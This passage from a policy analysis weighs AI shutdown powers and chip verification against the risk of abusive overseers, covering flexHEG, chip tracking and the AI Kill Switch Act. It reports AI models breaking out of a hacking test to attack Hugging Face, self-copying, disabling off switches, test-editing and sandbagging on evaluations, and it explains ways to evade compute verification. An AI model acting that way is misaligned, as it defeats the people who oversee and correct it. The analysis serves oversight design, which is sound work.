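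4. When the owner needs to prove something, the guarantee processor signs a short statement, such as that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train. The verifier, perhaps a foreign government, learns whether the model stayed under the limit but not the exact amount or how the model works.
5. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret key, so the chip can no longer sign statements. The sensors could also trigger tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently.

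The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Without that separation, a hacker or an abusive overseer might be able to use it to destroy chips anywhere in the world.

Measuring the compute behind a model is hard because thousands of chips pass results back and forth, so the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne (2025) solve this in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* by having each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every chip that contributed. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data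 AI chips normally exchange.

A developer could still cheat by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as if it were ordinary outside data. One defence is to impose a three-month delay before a chip can use large amounts of unexplained data. If each run is limited to 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take about 30 months.

The guarantee processor also has to check that the AI chip did the calculations its owner declared. It could repeat a random sample of them. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of the calculations and the guarantee processor repeated 500, the chance of catching at least one false entry would be more than 99 per cent:

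1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

Developers could even prove that they had not trained a forbidden model by accounting for everything their chips had done and showing that this work used the chips' full capacity, leaving none for a secret project. But this works only for chips the verifier knows about, so Aarne and colleagues expect an international system to need monitors at chip factories and a register of powerful chips.

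### Private proof can still serve an abuser

In their 2025 study, O'Gara and colleagues oppose giving government agencies unrestricted access to models and chip activity, because agencies could abuse it in many ways. They want chips to disclose only narrowly defined facts, with the owner's knowledge and preferably consent, and they would monitor only hardware that could contribute to a catastrophe. They also warn that hackers would target any agency with a detailed view of the AI industry, even if its staff were honest.

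Aarne and Petrie argue that a verification-only system would add little to a government's power. The chip's owner would always know what the chip was proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. A government that wants mass surveillance also has many other ways to carry it out.

This is a good argument about secrecy, but a government can abuse a proof that reveals no secrets. Petrie and colleagues suggest that flexHEG might verify which data a developer used, or whether the developer trained a model to follow a constitution, meaning a written set of principles. A dictator could demand proof that no model had learned from banned newspapers, or that every model followed a constitution praising the ruling party. Such proofs would make censorship much easier to enforce, even though they kept developers' trade secrets safe.

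The same proof could protect against a coup. A legislature could require military suppliers to show that they had trained their models on the published constitution, which would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. The added risk of abuse therefore depends heavily on who may demand a proof and for what purpose. A law could list the facts that overseers may ask a developer to prove, such as the size of a training run, and make any other demand invalid.

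### Who may change the ruleset?

A flexHEG is flexible because its owner can update its firmware, the basic software that controls a device. Updates let engineers fix security flaws and respond to new dangers, but an update could also turn a chip that only verifies into one that carries out commands.

Suppose a country imports chips that only prove how much compute their owners have used. Three years later, an update requires each owner to obtain a monthly licence, and the next update lets the overseers refuse a licence to any user they consider dangerous. The overseers now have an off switch without any change to the hardware.

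Updates could require approval from the chip's owner or from a quorum of states. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could itself change who must approve the next one. If any three of five states can sign an update, those three could hand all future decisions to a single government. Designers should therefore require broader agreement to change the approval rule than to make ordinary repairs.

Overseers also need a way to make owners install updates. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that specify the oldest firmware a chip may run, so a chip with older firmware stops working when its current licence expires. If updates are voluntary, owners can reject an abusive one, but they can also reject a new safety rule or leave a security flaw unfixed.

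Dalrymple's original vision would have put permanent limits on future rules. No update could have made chips report to the authorities, and no authority would have needed to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Engineers would have to define forbidden rules precisely in software that nobody could later correct. A ban on chips contacting the government, for example, might not prevent a rule that disables a chip until its owner emails the government the same information. The people with power over the rules might also refuse to accept permanent limits on it.

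They therefore think that using flexHEG only for verification, with no forced updates, best preserves the spirit of the original idea. This is also the safer choice for someone who mainly fears abusive overseers, but it may seem too weak to someone more worried about rogue AI, because an owner who intends to break an agreement can stop providing proof and keep using the chips.

### Can overseers single out dangerous work?

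Critics of strict chip controls argue that no known technique can identify or prevent only the excessively risky uses of AI chips while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly everyone else. They see no real precedent for such a technique in the history of computing.

The flexHEG designers accept much of this. Petrie and colleagues note that when an AI searches software for flaws, the chip performs the same calculations whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them, so no guarantee processor can detect the difference. They also accept that many safety properties are still too vague for a chip to check, and that early versions would need occasional inspections and a register of owners and locations. These limits rule out the perfect privacy Dalrymple envisions.

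The two sides mainly disagree about whether overseers need to know what a computation is for. The designers think a few measurable facts, such as the size of a training run or a model's score on a safety test, could be enough to manage some of the worst dangers. A chip could prove those facts privately. The critics are considering controls strict enough to stop dangerous AI altogether, and they doubt that any such measurement could separate dangerous uses from the many legitimate ones.

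They also disagree about what would happen without private verification. Petrie and colleagues expect that governments convinced of a nuclear-scale danger would impose oversight anyway, so flexHEG could make it less intrusive. The critics see the severity of the controls as a reason to question whether governments should impose them.

The designers have the better case on large training runs. A limit on training compute does not depend on anyone's intentions, and a developer could show that it stayed below the limit without revealing its methods. The critics are more convincing about the use of finished models, which matters more for catching an escaped agent. Neither side clearly has the better case on safety tests. A flexHEG could let an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions, and engineers have already built a prototype of this using existing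 security features. But a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to rule this out while preserving privacy.

### From design to working hardware

In April 2025, flexHEG was still a research programme. Petrie and Aarne divided the remaining work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of each chip's calculations, and software that checks this record against the rules. Their estimates add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, and they suggested a budget of $10 million to $100 million.

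Some of the technology already existed. One flexHEG prototype used precise measurements of a chip's power consumption, and IBM and Private Machines sold secure enclosures with the highest US government rating. But those enclosures protect small security chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in.

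Petrie and Aarne thought engineers might add flexHEG to existing hardware within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. If manufacturers had to build it into new chips, designing those chips and displacing the older ones at the frontier would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years. Someone who expects a takeover within three years cannot rely on either approach.

Location checks have advanced faster. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips and estimates their location from signal delays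 and data sent by the servers.

This shows that large-scale tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but it is weaker evidence that tracking would work against a determined smuggler or a hostile state. Petrie and Aarne warn that even software backed by a chip's own security features is probably not safe from a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access to the machine.

### Why buyers fear hidden backdoors

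Buyers may accept a tracking function that everyone can inspect but still worry that the chip contains an undisclosed one. China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA of hiding kill switches in its chips. NVIDIA denied it, but that could not settle the matter, because a company with a secret backdoor would also deny having one.

Fleet Intelligence does not contradict that denial, because a backdoor is secret and customers know they are running this software. But a neocloud that must run it to keep buying chips has little choice. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the software can track processors for US government audits. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what else the US government might later require NVIDIA to collect.

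In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed the Clipper chip, which had a built-in way for government agencies to listen to phone calls if they could show legal authority. Concerns about privacy and security flaws kept it from wide use, as O'Gara and colleagues recount. Aarne and Petrie write that people have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards. They expect weaknesses in a physical enclosure to be even harder to spot, because the science of physical security is less developed than cryptography.

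One remedy is to publish the design, let rival states examine it, and then take random chips apart to see whether they match. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply, the chance of finding at least one would be about 63 per cent:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Testing a random 0.1 per cent of devices could deter someone who needs thousands of compromised chips to train a forbidden model. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and that device would very probably go untested.

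Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor for the same AI chip, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to secretly approve something. However, this would make sabotage easier, because either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor disagree.

Even a perfect inspection would cover only the chip as it left the factory. If a government can force owners to install updates, it does not need a hidden backdoor.

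### The chip-tracking bill in Congress

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is close to becoming law. It would require the Commerce Department to make rules for tracking or counting exported AI chips, as Faisal explains. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in how much they would reveal. For example, an inspector's yearly chip count would reveal much less than a server that contacts the chips every hour.

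The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. NVIDIA's use of signal delays in Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

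Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott first supported the chip bills on December 3, Political Wire reports in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to join the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Congress had not passed the package as of December 4. Lawmakers can still remove a measure before the final vote, and they dropped a different chip bill in 2025 after NVIDIA lobbied against it with White House support.

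The Chip Security Act is mainly an anti-smuggling measure and would do little to stop a rogue AI directly. It covers exported chips, so it would not help American officials find an escaped agent in an Ohio data centre, though it might help keep large numbers of chips out of places where nobody could find or inspect them. Checking only which country a chip was in would probably add little to the risk of abuse, but requiring exact addresses and constant reports would give Washington a detailed map of other countries' computing power.

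### Watching ever smaller machines

Compute tracking works best when dangerous AI needs a huge number of chips, but better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the number needed for a given ability. Buterin expects that a task that needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today and will take only one chip five years from now. If the number falls by the same proportion each year, it will be about 1,600 after one year, 250 after two, 40 after three and 6 after four. Within two years, a rule that covers clusters of at least 1,000 chips would no longer cover a cluster just large enough to train the model.

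Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness. They expect that better algorithms could eventually make computations below a fixed limit dangerous, and that older chips without flexHEG would cause the same problem. Better algorithms would also make escaped and stolen models easier to hide, because a model with a given level of ability would need less hardware.

As dangerous AI comes to need less hardware, overseers will want to watch smaller machines, most of which belong to people doing nothing dangerous. Suppose 20 organisations own clusters of 10,000 chips or more, and 20,000 own clusters of ten or more. If each group contains one dangerous owner, and a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent owners, checking the first group will rarely produce a false alarm, but checking the second will leave overseers with about 200 innocent owners to investigate. They will also hold records on a thousand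 times as many owners, which would be far more useful to an abuser.

Some supporters of compute tracking would accept that overseers lose sight of older abilities. O'Gara and colleagues want overseers to concentrate on the frontier, where the compute used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. A compute threshold that rises with the frontier would keep covering the newest models but not ordinary users. This is reasonable only if society can build defences against each new ability before it reaches small machines, which would fall below the threshold.

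O'Gara and colleagues recommend reviewing the rules at least once a year, and admit that many of their mechanisms would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices. An annual review could loosen controls that no longer work, but it would also give overseers a regular opportunity to ask for more controls.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a firmer limit, under which chips that enforce rules would always allow any computation on a small enough cluster with a slow enough connection to the outside world. Engineers could set the maximum size to match the computing power criminals could obtain anyway. Early versions of the hardware probably could not do this reliably, but a law could set a similar limit by naming the smallest cluster that overseers may track. The overseers would then have to persuade the legislature before extending their monitoring to laptops.

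## Testing a real bill against both fears: the AI Kill Switch Act of 2026

A legislature that wants to limit overseers has to write the limits into the law that creates their powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, gives an idea of how hard that is. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

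Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Two weeks later Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-September, Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reported that it was still in committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors must start again. Semafor reported that a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and majority leader John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

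### What the bill would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that meet three tests. The company must operate an AI system whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to third parties, for example through a hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. TechTarget expects the revenue test to limit the bill to major AI developers and systems builders.

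The Secretary could issue an order after a "covered incident", which means one of these events:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
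- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement. The order could range from suspending one account to shutting down the whole model, as long as it was proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which the department would then check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations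 up to $2 million, in both cases after a hearing.

### The sponsors' case

No law requires developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. This result does not show whom voters would trust to use the switch.

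Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, offers a better argument for the bill. He told Hall that companies have weak incentives to use a switch, even where building one is trivial. A company that shuts down a product loses money and customers, so it may wait too long. A government order could overcome that reluctance, and would also bind competitors whose models had the same fault.

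The sponsors also want a clear procedure so that the government doesn't have to improvise. They point out that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar complaint from Rozenshtein, that Washington has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for using it.

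### What someone who fears rogue AI would find missing

The bill leaves out several systems that could be dangerous.

| System | Would the bill reach it? |
|---|---|
| A model that a large developer sells | Yes |
| An unreleased model at the same company | Probably |
| Any model at a company that sells nothing | No |
| Published weights running on other people's machines | No, in practice |
| AI that a government agency builds and runs itself | No |

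The bill's wording leaves it unclear whether unreleased models are covered. A company would need an off switch for "a covered technology of such covered entity", which seems to include models it has not released. But the company could argue that the duty applies only to the technology that earned the $500 million. The bill would not apply to a company that kept all its AI to itself, however capable the AI became. It would also not apply to a company in its first year of large sales, because the revenue test uses the previous year.

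The bill would not cover most uses of open-weight models. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open model might have to be able to stop its own copies, but this would not affect copies run by anyone else.

The cost threshold also weakens over time. If cloud prices fall by 30 per cent a year, a model that would need $140 million of computing today would need $98 million a year later, and the bill would no longer cover it.

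Another gap appears in the scenario from the Brown study by Colgan and colleagues, in which a mid-sized firm adapts a model for hacking work. The firm would probably earn too little for the bill to apply to it. A shutdown would then depend on whether the adapted agent still counted as the original developer's technology and whether the developer had kept any control over it.

### Would it have covered the July incident?

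The exception for testing might exclude the incident that brought the bill publicity. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the disclosure, and the incident may have influenced that timing. It cannot have shaped the wording, because the text carries a drafting stamp of July 13, before OpenAI knew about the attack.

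Lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass OpenAI's test when they broke into Hugging Face. In any case, an order would have come too late, because Hugging Face had locked the agents out six days before OpenAI discovered what they had done.

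The sponsors' other example, the June order against Anthropic, fits even less well. The order concerned the danger that people would misuse a model, not that the model would act on its own. Nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million of damage. No covered incident seems to have occurred, so the bill would probably not have given the Secretary the power to act.

### What can an order achieve after an incident?

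A power that begins only after an incident can still help against a rogue AI, because an incident need not be a disaster. If a model is caught hiding one action from a monitor, the Secretary could order its shutdown before it had hurt anyone. This would be most useful against clumsy systems that reveal themselves early, because a system that hid its actions successfully would cause no known incident to trigger the power.

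The reporting deadline is a more avoidable weakness. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, five times as long as OpenAI's agents needed to reach Hugging Face. A company would also face no penalty for any technical defect it corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so an off switch could stay broken for a month.

The fines may be too small for the largest companies. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year from a model would take in $100 million a day, so it might choose to pay $20 million in fines rather than obey. The Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order, but that would take time.

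These gaps reduce the benefit in the break-even rule. The illustrative switch from earlier prevented 21 per cent of takeovers. Suppose the bill would reach only 40 per cent of those cases in time. Its share would then be

0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084

or 8.4 per cent. If the chance of takeover is 10 per cent, the bill removes 0.84 percentage points of risk. If abuse would be as bad as a takeover and there is a 20 per cent chance of a willing overseer, the bill is worth having only if its powers would be decisive for that overseer less than about 4 per cent of the time.

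### What someone who fears the overseer would find

The broad definition of an incident makes early action possible, but it also gives the Secretary a great deal of discretion. The sponsors' press release describes a power over AI that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not require any harm for a loss-of-control scenario. If a company tells an agent to repair a program and the agent instead edits the test so that the broken program passes, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. A Secretary who wanted to act against a large AI company could probably find an incident like this to use as an excuse.

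The reporting duty adds to this problem. If minor misbehaviour is common, every company will fail to report some of it, and the department could choose which ones to fine.

The Secretary would also decide whom the law covers, by updating the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of the law taking effect and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider costs to small businesses, national security, the models' capabilities and how developers release their weights, along with any other factor the Secretary thought relevant. Someone who fears rogue AI might welcome this, because the Secretary could add a secretive company or lower the cost threshold as training became cheaper. But the Secretary could also add an opponent's small supplier or leave out a large, politically friendly company. Only Congress could change the definition of an incident, but that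 limit matters less because the definition is already so broad.

The power over individual accounts is the most worrying for political freedom. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law or a violation of the company's terms of service. The bill does not clearly require a company to suspend an account just because the Secretary flags it. But after an incident, an emergency order could include such suspensions, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might suspend flagged accounts without waiting for an order.

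Suppose a model has hidden an action from its monitor, and on the Thursday before a Tuesday election the Secretary orders the model's developer to suspend several accounts. One belongs to an opposition campaign, which the Secretary accuses of breaking the terms of service. The same day, within the 48 hours allowed, the developer asks the Secretary to reconsider, but its petition does not pause the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal. The campaign could still be without its account when the polls close, and the bill does not let the campaign itself appeal.

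The company could also argue in court that suspending the campaign was out of proportion to the incident. It would have 60 days to file, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges to rule. The case would go to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while the case over that designation continued.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the order was justified. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report describing the incident and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline for it. Nonpublic information from companies would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a public account of how to disable a monitor would help attackers. But the secrecy would also hide much of the evidence that could expose a false emergency. Neither an order nor the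 law itself would have an end date.

The bill also does not exempt commercial models on Pentagon computers, so it could strengthen the Pentagon's argument that a supplier able to switch off its models is a security risk.

### How much would the protections help?

The most important protection is that companies would hold the switches. An abusive Secretary would need a company's staff to carry out the order, whereas a signal sent directly to the chips would not require their help. The department would also have to explain its decision to Congress, and the duty to notify users would make a secret shutdown difficult. Because the weights would be preserved, a company could restore its model if a court cancelled the order.

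The press release says the bill would "establish" a graduated response, but the text only requires the Secretary to consider one. Every order would have to be proportionate, though the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it is.

Consulting two other officials would add little protection against abuse. The president appoints all three, so a president who wanted an abusive order could pressure them together. The bill therefore creates a single overseer, in the sense used in the earlier quorum examples.

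Klaassen and Frazier argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger AI kill switches, what the switches would shut off and when using them would be justified. H.R. 9917 states clearly who would trigger a shutdown and lists many options for what to shut off. Their criticism is strongest on when a shutdown would be justified, because the bill's definition of an incident could cover anything from a massacre to an agent cheating on a test.

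The bill leaves export law unchanged, so an official who did not want to report to Congress could still do what the Commerce Department did in June. This weakens the defense that the government already has cruder powers and that the bill's procedure is better than the one used in June.

### The objection that switches create new targets

Some critics worry more about hackers than about the Secretary. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* argues that mandatory switches would make critical infrastructure less secure. An enemy that got into a developer's shutdown system could disable every hospital or utility that relied on that developer's model. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title.

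The comparison with the Clipper chip and its wiretap access is only partly fair, because this bill would give the government no key and no access to conversations. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off. The danger grows if the law leads companies to add remote switches to copies on their customers' machines. The bill would make the Secretary consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but would not require a backup for customers who cannot do without the model.

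A switch could also fail to stop the AI. Semafor notes that models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches. A company should therefore keep its shutdown system on machines that its AI agents cannot reach, but the bill does not specify this.

### Other proposals in Washington, California and Britain

Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House proposal from Representative Kean among other recent efforts to require AI kill switches. A bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan relies instead on inspection before release. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, independent verifiers would monitor the most powerful models, and if they found one too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. This would let officials act before an incident,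 but only with a judge's approval. The process would be too slow to stop an agent that had already escaped.

California is also considering a kill switch. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of September 18 revived an idea he had vetoed in 2024, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff alongside independent audits, but did not require a shutoff, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The options included placing independent verifiers inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

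The recommendations that followed in November went further. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that they would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and so would cover models before release. The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as applying to systems that officials "deem dangerous", which sounds even broader than the federal definition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation in January.

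If both governments had this power, either could stop a model alone. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of capture and a 30 per cent chance of failing to act, as in the earlier illustration, adding the second government would cut the chance that nobody acts from 30 to 9 per cent but raise the chance of a wrongful halt from 5 to almost 10 per cent.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that a British switch would not stop superintelligent AI created in the United States. The objection is much weaker against an American law, although Chinese models with open weights would remain out of its reach. Sobel's amendment, the British proposal described earlier, is stricter than H.R. 9917 because it requires a catastrophic risk and sets a deadline for the report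 to Parliament. But it would let the minister close a whole data centre, including computers unrelated to the AI.

### Amendments that would improve the bill

Amending the bill to address only one of the two fears may not be enough. Suppose the bill's powers would make the decisive difference for 10 per cent of overseers willing to abuse power, which adds 2 percentage points of abuse risk. Suppose also that closing the gaps in coverage would double the bill's benefit, that better checks on the Secretary would cut the 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that neither set of amendments would affect the other.

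| Version of the bill | Takeover risk removed, in points | Abuse risk added, in points |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| With wider coverage only | 1.68 | 2.0 |
| With better checks only | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| With both | 1.68 | 0.8 |

If abuse and takeover are equally bad, the original bill does more harm than good. Wider coverage alone does not change that, and better checks alone make the bill only just worthwhile. With both, it removes about twice as much risk as it adds. The figures are invented, but the following changes could plausibly move the real ones in the same directions.

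| Amendment | Fear it serves | Cost to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Count an incident that begins in a test once it affects outside systems | Rogue AI | Very little |
| Cover internal models, including those of companies that sell nothing | Rogue AI, and secret plots by company leaders | The government learns more about unreleased models |
| Require a first report within 24 hours instead of 15 days | Rogue AI | Very little, if the duty covers only serious incidents |
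| Remove violations of law or terms of service as grounds for suspending accounts | Abusive overseers | Almost none, since accounts that risk a covered incident remain included |
| Report to Congress within seven days and publish a summary | Abusive overseers | None, if the summary leaves out technical details |
| Let suspended users appeal, with a decision within 48 hours | Abusive overseers | Some extra work during an emergency |
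| Make changes to coverage lapse after a year unless Congress approves them | Abusive overseers | A useful extension may lapse |
| End each order after three days unless a judge renews it | Abusive overseers | A judge may wrongly let a dangerous model restart |
| Allow a three-day order on strong evidence that an incident is imminent | Rogue AI | More opportunities for false emergencies |
| Forbid the use of export law to shut down a model for users inside the United States | Abusive overseers | The government loses a backup power |

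Military systems need a separate rule. Congress could exempt Pentagon copies from the developer's switch but require the Pentagon to keep its own switch, test it regularly and report the results to the congressional defence committees. This would help against a rogue military AI without giving a private company control over a weapon. It would do little to stop a president who wanted to use that weapon illegally, because the president would command the people holding the switch.

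Requiring a judge's approval after three days would make the bill less effective against takeover, but it may still be worthwhile. If judges wrongly refused to renew one justified order in ten, and a takeover followed every time, the amended bill would cut takeover risk by about 1.51 points instead of 1.68. The requirement would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of abuse by more than 0.17 points. To make wrongful refusals less likely, Congress could name several judges in advance, give them security clearances and technical advisers, and have them rehearse with the department.

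The three-day order before an incident is harder to judge. It could stop a model that investigators had caught preparing to escape, but an official could also use it to close a company over a vague suspicion. Congress could require the Secretary to give a judge the evidence within hours, and could forbid a second order based on the same facts. Someone who fears the overseer might still reject the power, but their case is weaker because the bill requires a judge to approve any extension.

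## Choosing measures that hold up whichever fear is right

Some of the amendments to the AI Kill Switch Act would reduce one risk while barely increasing the other. A designer who cannot tell which risk is larger should look for more measures like these. A measure is robust if it lowers one risk without raising the other or, failing that, if its regret can never be very large. Regret measures how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the situation that arose.

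### Regret in a worked example

Suppose a designer can choose a central switch under one overseer, no central controls, or a constrained switch that needs a quorum and whose orders soon expire. The losses in this table are invented, on a scale where 100 is the worst.

| Choice | Loss if the rogue-AI fear is right | Loss if the overseer fear is right | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central switch | 20 | 80 | 60 |
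| No central controls | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Constrained switch | 40 | 35 | 20 |

If the rogue-AI fear is right, the central switch is the best choice, with a loss of 20. The constrained switch has a loss of 40, so its regret is 20. If the overseer fear is right, having no central controls is best, also with a loss of 20. The constrained switch then has a loss of 35, so its regret is 15. Its worst regret across the two cases is therefore 20.

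The constrained switch also does well if the designer is willing to put weights on the two fears. If the rogue-AI fear has weight p, the expected losses are:

Central switch: 20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p

No central controls: 80p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 60p

Constrained switch: 40p + 35(1 − p) = 35 + 5p

The constrained switch has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 27 and 69 per cent. Someone who thinks one fear is twice as likely to be right as the other would choose it, whichever fear that is.

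These results assume that the constrained switch works. If the quorum is often too slow, and the loss against a rogue AI is 60 instead of 40, the range of weights at which the constrained switch is the best choice shrinks to about 43 to 53 per cent, and its worst regret doubles to 40. If abusers also find a way around the expiry rule, raising the loss against abusive overseers from 35 to 50, the constrained switch is not the best choice at any weighting. At even weights it loses 55, while each of the other choices loses 50.

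But its worst regret would be only 40, so a designer who considered only regret would still build it. The result could be a switch too slow to stop an AI but still useful to a tyrant. A compromise can fail both sides like this even though each got something it asked for. One drill against a skilled AI and another against an abusive overseer would be worth running.

Many measures can be adopted with or without a switch. If audits took 5 points off both losses, they would improve every row of the table, so the designer could adopt them before choosing a row.

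### What would make a coup harder

Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups has the largest collection of such measures. It recommends rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical ways to enforce them, and giving more people the knowledge and power to object. These measures are aimed at human plotters, but plotters and misaligned AIs often both depend on a goal going unnoticed or on getting past the controls, so several of the measures would hinder both.

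Under the proposed rules, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone evade a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. Governments would buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought adds that having several suppliers would help much less if they all relied on one company's models.

Forethought accepts that a leader strong enough to seize power might first remove many of the safeguards, but argues that other powerful people would resist losing their information or their vote, and that safeguards would still deter opportunists. It also argued that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has since made that less reassuring, because the government could still punish the company for terms it could not rewrite.

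### Audits for hidden goals

An alignment audit checks whether a model has hidden objectives. It helps with both risks, because auditors look for much the same thing whether a chief executive planted the objective or it arose by accident in training.

The most direct evidence is a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which several teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. According to Forethought, the teams that could see the training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors should therefore see the training data, as well as the model's internals, the training code and its change history, because creating a well-hidden loyalty may require unusual code. Still, this was one experiment, and a company far ahead of its auditors might hide a loyalty much better.

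Auditors will also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit catches 70 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 14 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so only 22 per cent of flagged models would be dangerous. An official looking for an excuse to close a company could cite a failed audit and sound responsible. If a second audit with independent errors flagged the same model, the chance that it was dangerous would rise to 80 per cent. A failed audit should therefore lead to another audit by different people before any long shutdown, though a short pause may be sensible in the meantime.

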